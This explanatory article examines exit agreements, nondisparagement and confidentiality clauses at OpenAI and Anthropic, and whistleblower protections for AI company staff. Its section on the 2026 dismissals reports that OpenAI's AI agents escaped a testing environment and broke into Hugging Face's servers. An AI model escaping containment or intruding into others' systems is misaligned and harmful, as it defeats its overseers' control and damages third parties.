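In July 2024 Habryka revealed that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a secret nondisparagement agreement in return for a significant financial incentive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on LessWrong that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June.

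He told people who had already signed and wanted to raise safety concerns that "we welcome that feedback and will not enforce the non-disparagement agreement". This promised not to enforce the agreement but did not release them from it. The promise covered only safety concerns, so someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's treatment of its staff could not safely rely on it. But "will not enforce" is a clearer promise than "does not intend to enforce", and a safety critic could more easily use it to argue promissory estoppel.

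McCandlish also told everyone who had signed that they were free to say so. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI to do the same, but the release email to the 2017 employee had not included this permission. McCandlish said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Habryka disputed that, and a former employee wrote that their own agreement had very explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence, but that Anthropic had since released them from it.

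A promise not to enforce may matter more to Anthropic's former staff than it did to OpenAI's. Anthropic offered severance pay that employees had not already earned, which is ordinary consideration for a contract, so its former staff would find it harder to argue that their agreements had been void from the start.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out its public rules for managing the risks of its models. By May 2025 it included a commitment not to impose nondisparagement obligations in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any nondisparagement clause Anthropic did offer would let signatories raise such concerns and disclose that the clause existed. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps the same wording.

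Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. An employee whose contract contains the safety exception has stronger protection, because Anthropic cannot remove the exception without the employee's agreement. People who signed the older agreements have no such exception, so unless Anthropic has released them individually, they depend on the policy and on what McCandlish wrote.

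## What can still keep a released employee silent?

Suppose OpenAI's emails released everyone who had signed, and an arbitrator would hold the company to them. Maya, the invented former employee with $2 million in vested units, could then criticise OpenAI without breaching the nondisparagement clause. But she would still depend on the company for a chance to sell her units, and the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining would still bind her.

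### Control over selling

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units. If it kept that promise, it could not use its power under the 2023 equity contract to cut a former employee's holding to zero. But the promise did not cover tender offers. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's control over tender offers its "ace in the hole" and wrote that if he were a former employee, he would sell at the next opportunity.

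Mowshowitz also worried about OpenAI's claimed right to buy units back at "fair market value", because the company officially valued them at $0. A buyback at that price would in effect cancel the units. The $0 figure may come from tax practice, which normally treats a claim on future profits as worth nothing on the day an employee receives it. An arbitrator would be unlikely to accept that figure for units that investors were buying for large sums, and Mowshowitz half hoped OpenAI would try.

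OpenAI told Piper that former employees had historically sold at the same price wherever they worked. That reassures people who join a competitor but, as Mowshowitz pointed out, not people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company. The answer also left out how much equity former employees could sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million, while current staff could sell $10 million. Later that month, CNBC reported that OpenAI would apply one limit to both groups.

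Former staff could take part in the sale to SoftBank that December. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business and converted its units into ordinary shares, which are much harder to value at $0. But the company was still private, and Ho could not sell his shares when he left in July 2026.

Even a small risk of exclusion from future sales can outweigh the risk of a lawsuit. Suppose Maya sees a 5% chance that criticising OpenAI would shut her out of those sales, and thinks exclusion would halve the value of her units. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $50,000, compared with $1,350 from the threat of a lawsuit once she had a release, on the earlier figures.

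Hilton asked OpenAI to remove this risk. After his own release in May 2024, he wrote on X that he believed the company's statement about tender offers was honest. But OpenAI had already used access to sales as a threat, so he expected many former employees to remain afraid of speaking out. He wanted a binding commitment not to retaliate and a legally enforceable promise that former employees would always have equal access to sales. Until then, he wrote, the public should not expect them to be candid. The single limit OpenAI adopted in June gave former staff fairer terms, but the company could change that policy.

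### Inside knowledge and professional ties

In the LessWrong comment where she described her release email, Barnes listed the biggest deterrents to safety criticism and put confidentiality agreements first. These agreements cover anything a person observed inside the company, so the nondisparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. Barnes, who had sold her equity in 2023, did not think money was what kept researchers quiet.

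That seriously limits criticism about safety. Anyone can criticise a published safety policy, but usually only insiders know whether staff followed it, how long they had to test a model and what they found. If Maya writes that OpenAI rushes its safety tests, the company can reply that she has offered no evidence, and she cannot answer by describing what she saw.

The second item on Barnes's list was the informal power of AI companies. They might be a little less willing to collaborate on research with a critic, or apply their confidentiality rules to that person more strictly. They might also fire the critic's colleagues, make those colleagues' lives harder, or lie to staff about the critic's conduct. Barnes also mentioned researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Hilton made a similar point about former staff in policy jobs, who have their own reasons to avoid looking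 partisan.

Her list comes from experience, not a survey. She is head of research at METR, which needs AI companies' cooperation to examine their models and records, so she may have faced more informal pressure than a software engineer would after changing jobs. But former employees who evaluate AI systems are also the ones whose criticism would be most useful.

Barnes wanted companies to protect staff who report safety concerns, even if their reports disclose confidential information. She also liked a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for companies to underline certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions. She thought this would suit promises to pause development when a model reached a certain level of capability. The proposal would help less in a small team, where managers could guess who had written a caveat.

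### The former staff who spoke

Gretchen Krueger, an AI policy researcher who gave notice on 14 May 2024, was among the first to speak after OpenAI changed its policy. She called in general terms for better decision-making, accountability and transparency at the company, and described no internal incidents.

In early June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the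 governor later vetoed, cited their complaint that companies had only "weak obligations" to share information about risks.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. The second was to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The third was to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after the other channels had failed. This last commitment would loosen the confidentiality agreement for former staff, which a release from nondisparagement cannot do.

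Kokotajlo, whose equity Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, signed under his own name. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Four of them still worked at OpenAI. The other two had left, but preferred not to be identified even after the company began releasing former staff. By April 2025, twelve former employees were willing to oppose OpenAI under their own names in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the business.

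OpenAI is not known to have sued or penalised a former employee for disparagement. This is consistent with its assurances, but there would also be no known cases if its threats had kept everyone quiet, or if private arbitration had kept a dispute out of public view.

The people who spoke may also have been freer than the rest. Some had sold their equity, and others had never signed. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who had become research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, posted a thread about the company when its board tried to remove Altman in 2023. Irving said that he had never owned OpenAI equity or, to his knowledge, been under a nondisparagement agreement with it. One reader of the canaries post took the thread as clear evidence that he was willing to disparage OpenAI, while another replied that he might be bound and carefully testing how much he could get away with.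 Since he was apparently never bound, his thread doesn't show what a signatory with $2 million at stake would dare to write.

### The dismissals of 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers.

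The dispute began after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spend six days examining internal records about the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni, who had also helped investigate the break-in, said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

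Wang, by contrast, said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and then couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI told NPR that all three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

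Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published specific allegations that the researchers could rebut. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a strong reason to protect it, since such details could help someone attack its systems. Even Mowshowitz, who criticized the exit agreements, considers confidentiality agreements necessary. But the researchers maintained in their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

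None of these reports connects the dismissals with a nondisparagement agreement. The researchers were current employees when OpenAI fired them, and all three criticised the company by name about a week later. OpenAI had power over them through their jobs and its rules on handling information. A company can use such rules to protect legitimate secrets or as a pretext for removing a critic. Colleagues who do not know which happened have good reason to talk less to outsiders, and the three warned that their dismissals were already having this effect. In 2024, Barnes had listed stricter enforcement of confidentiality rules among the ways a company could pressure a critic.

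OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026 had already raised similar doubts. In the weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

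### What whistleblower law adds

A release lets Maya tell anyone what she thinks of OpenAI, as long as she uses public information. Whistleblower laws can protect her if she shares confidential information, but only with certain recipients.

| Protection | Covers former staff? | Information | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from nondisparagement | Yes, those it names | Public | Anyone |
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Yes | Possible breaches of securities law | The securities regulator |
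| California's SB 53 and general whistleblower law | Not expressly | Breaches of law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | Government authorities, managers and colleagues with power to act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Yes | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and colleagues with power to act |

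In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for such reports. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up federal whistleblower rewards. The exit agreement OpenAI used in 2024 preserved the right to give information to government agencies, which weakens the first two allegations for that document but not for other or earlier agreements.

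Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted these allegations in a letter to Altman that August (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). They asked which document would govern if OpenAI's employment agreements conflicted with its handbook, which let staff report to any government agency. They also cited a 31 July letter in which Kwon told other senators that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees, and they asked for copies of what the company had sent those employees. Kwon's assurance was stronger than the one some former employees had received in May.

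California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk from AI. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the definition might cover only part of a safety team, or it might extend to anyone who works on information security. The state's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report breaches of law, which now include materially false statements by the largest developers about catastrophic risks. Neither law protects contractors.

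A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI objected that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that employees can rarely calculate how much harm a new kind of risk might cause. A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, although the employee can also sue for damages.

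SB 53 also bars developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from taking such reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the appropriate people inside the company, according to the text on FindLaw. A former safety researcher could argue that this rule still limits an agreement she signed as an employee, but her case would be clearer if the law named former employees. The rule would not help her publish the same information, because SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

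The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Chuck Grassley, expressly covers former employees and former contractors. It would protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues imagined an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. For the bill to protect her, she would have to reasonably believe that her employer was failing to deal with such a danger. For SB 53 to protect a report of the risk itself, she would have to be a covered employee with reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

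The bill would also forbid retaliation through the terms of "post-employment". If OpenAI barred Maya from a tender offer because she had given evidence to Congress, she could argue that it had broken this rule. She could complain to the Department of Labor and sue the company in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her to arbitrate first.

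Neither the bill nor SB 53 would have protected the three researchers for sharing information with an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quoted, knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Lawmakers who disagreed would have to decide which private organisations could receive a company's secrets. The argument for such a law is that an evaluator like METR may understand a technical warning better than a prosecutor or a member of Congress.

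Congress had not passed Grassley's bill by August 2026. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower provisions. Grassley's original bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.
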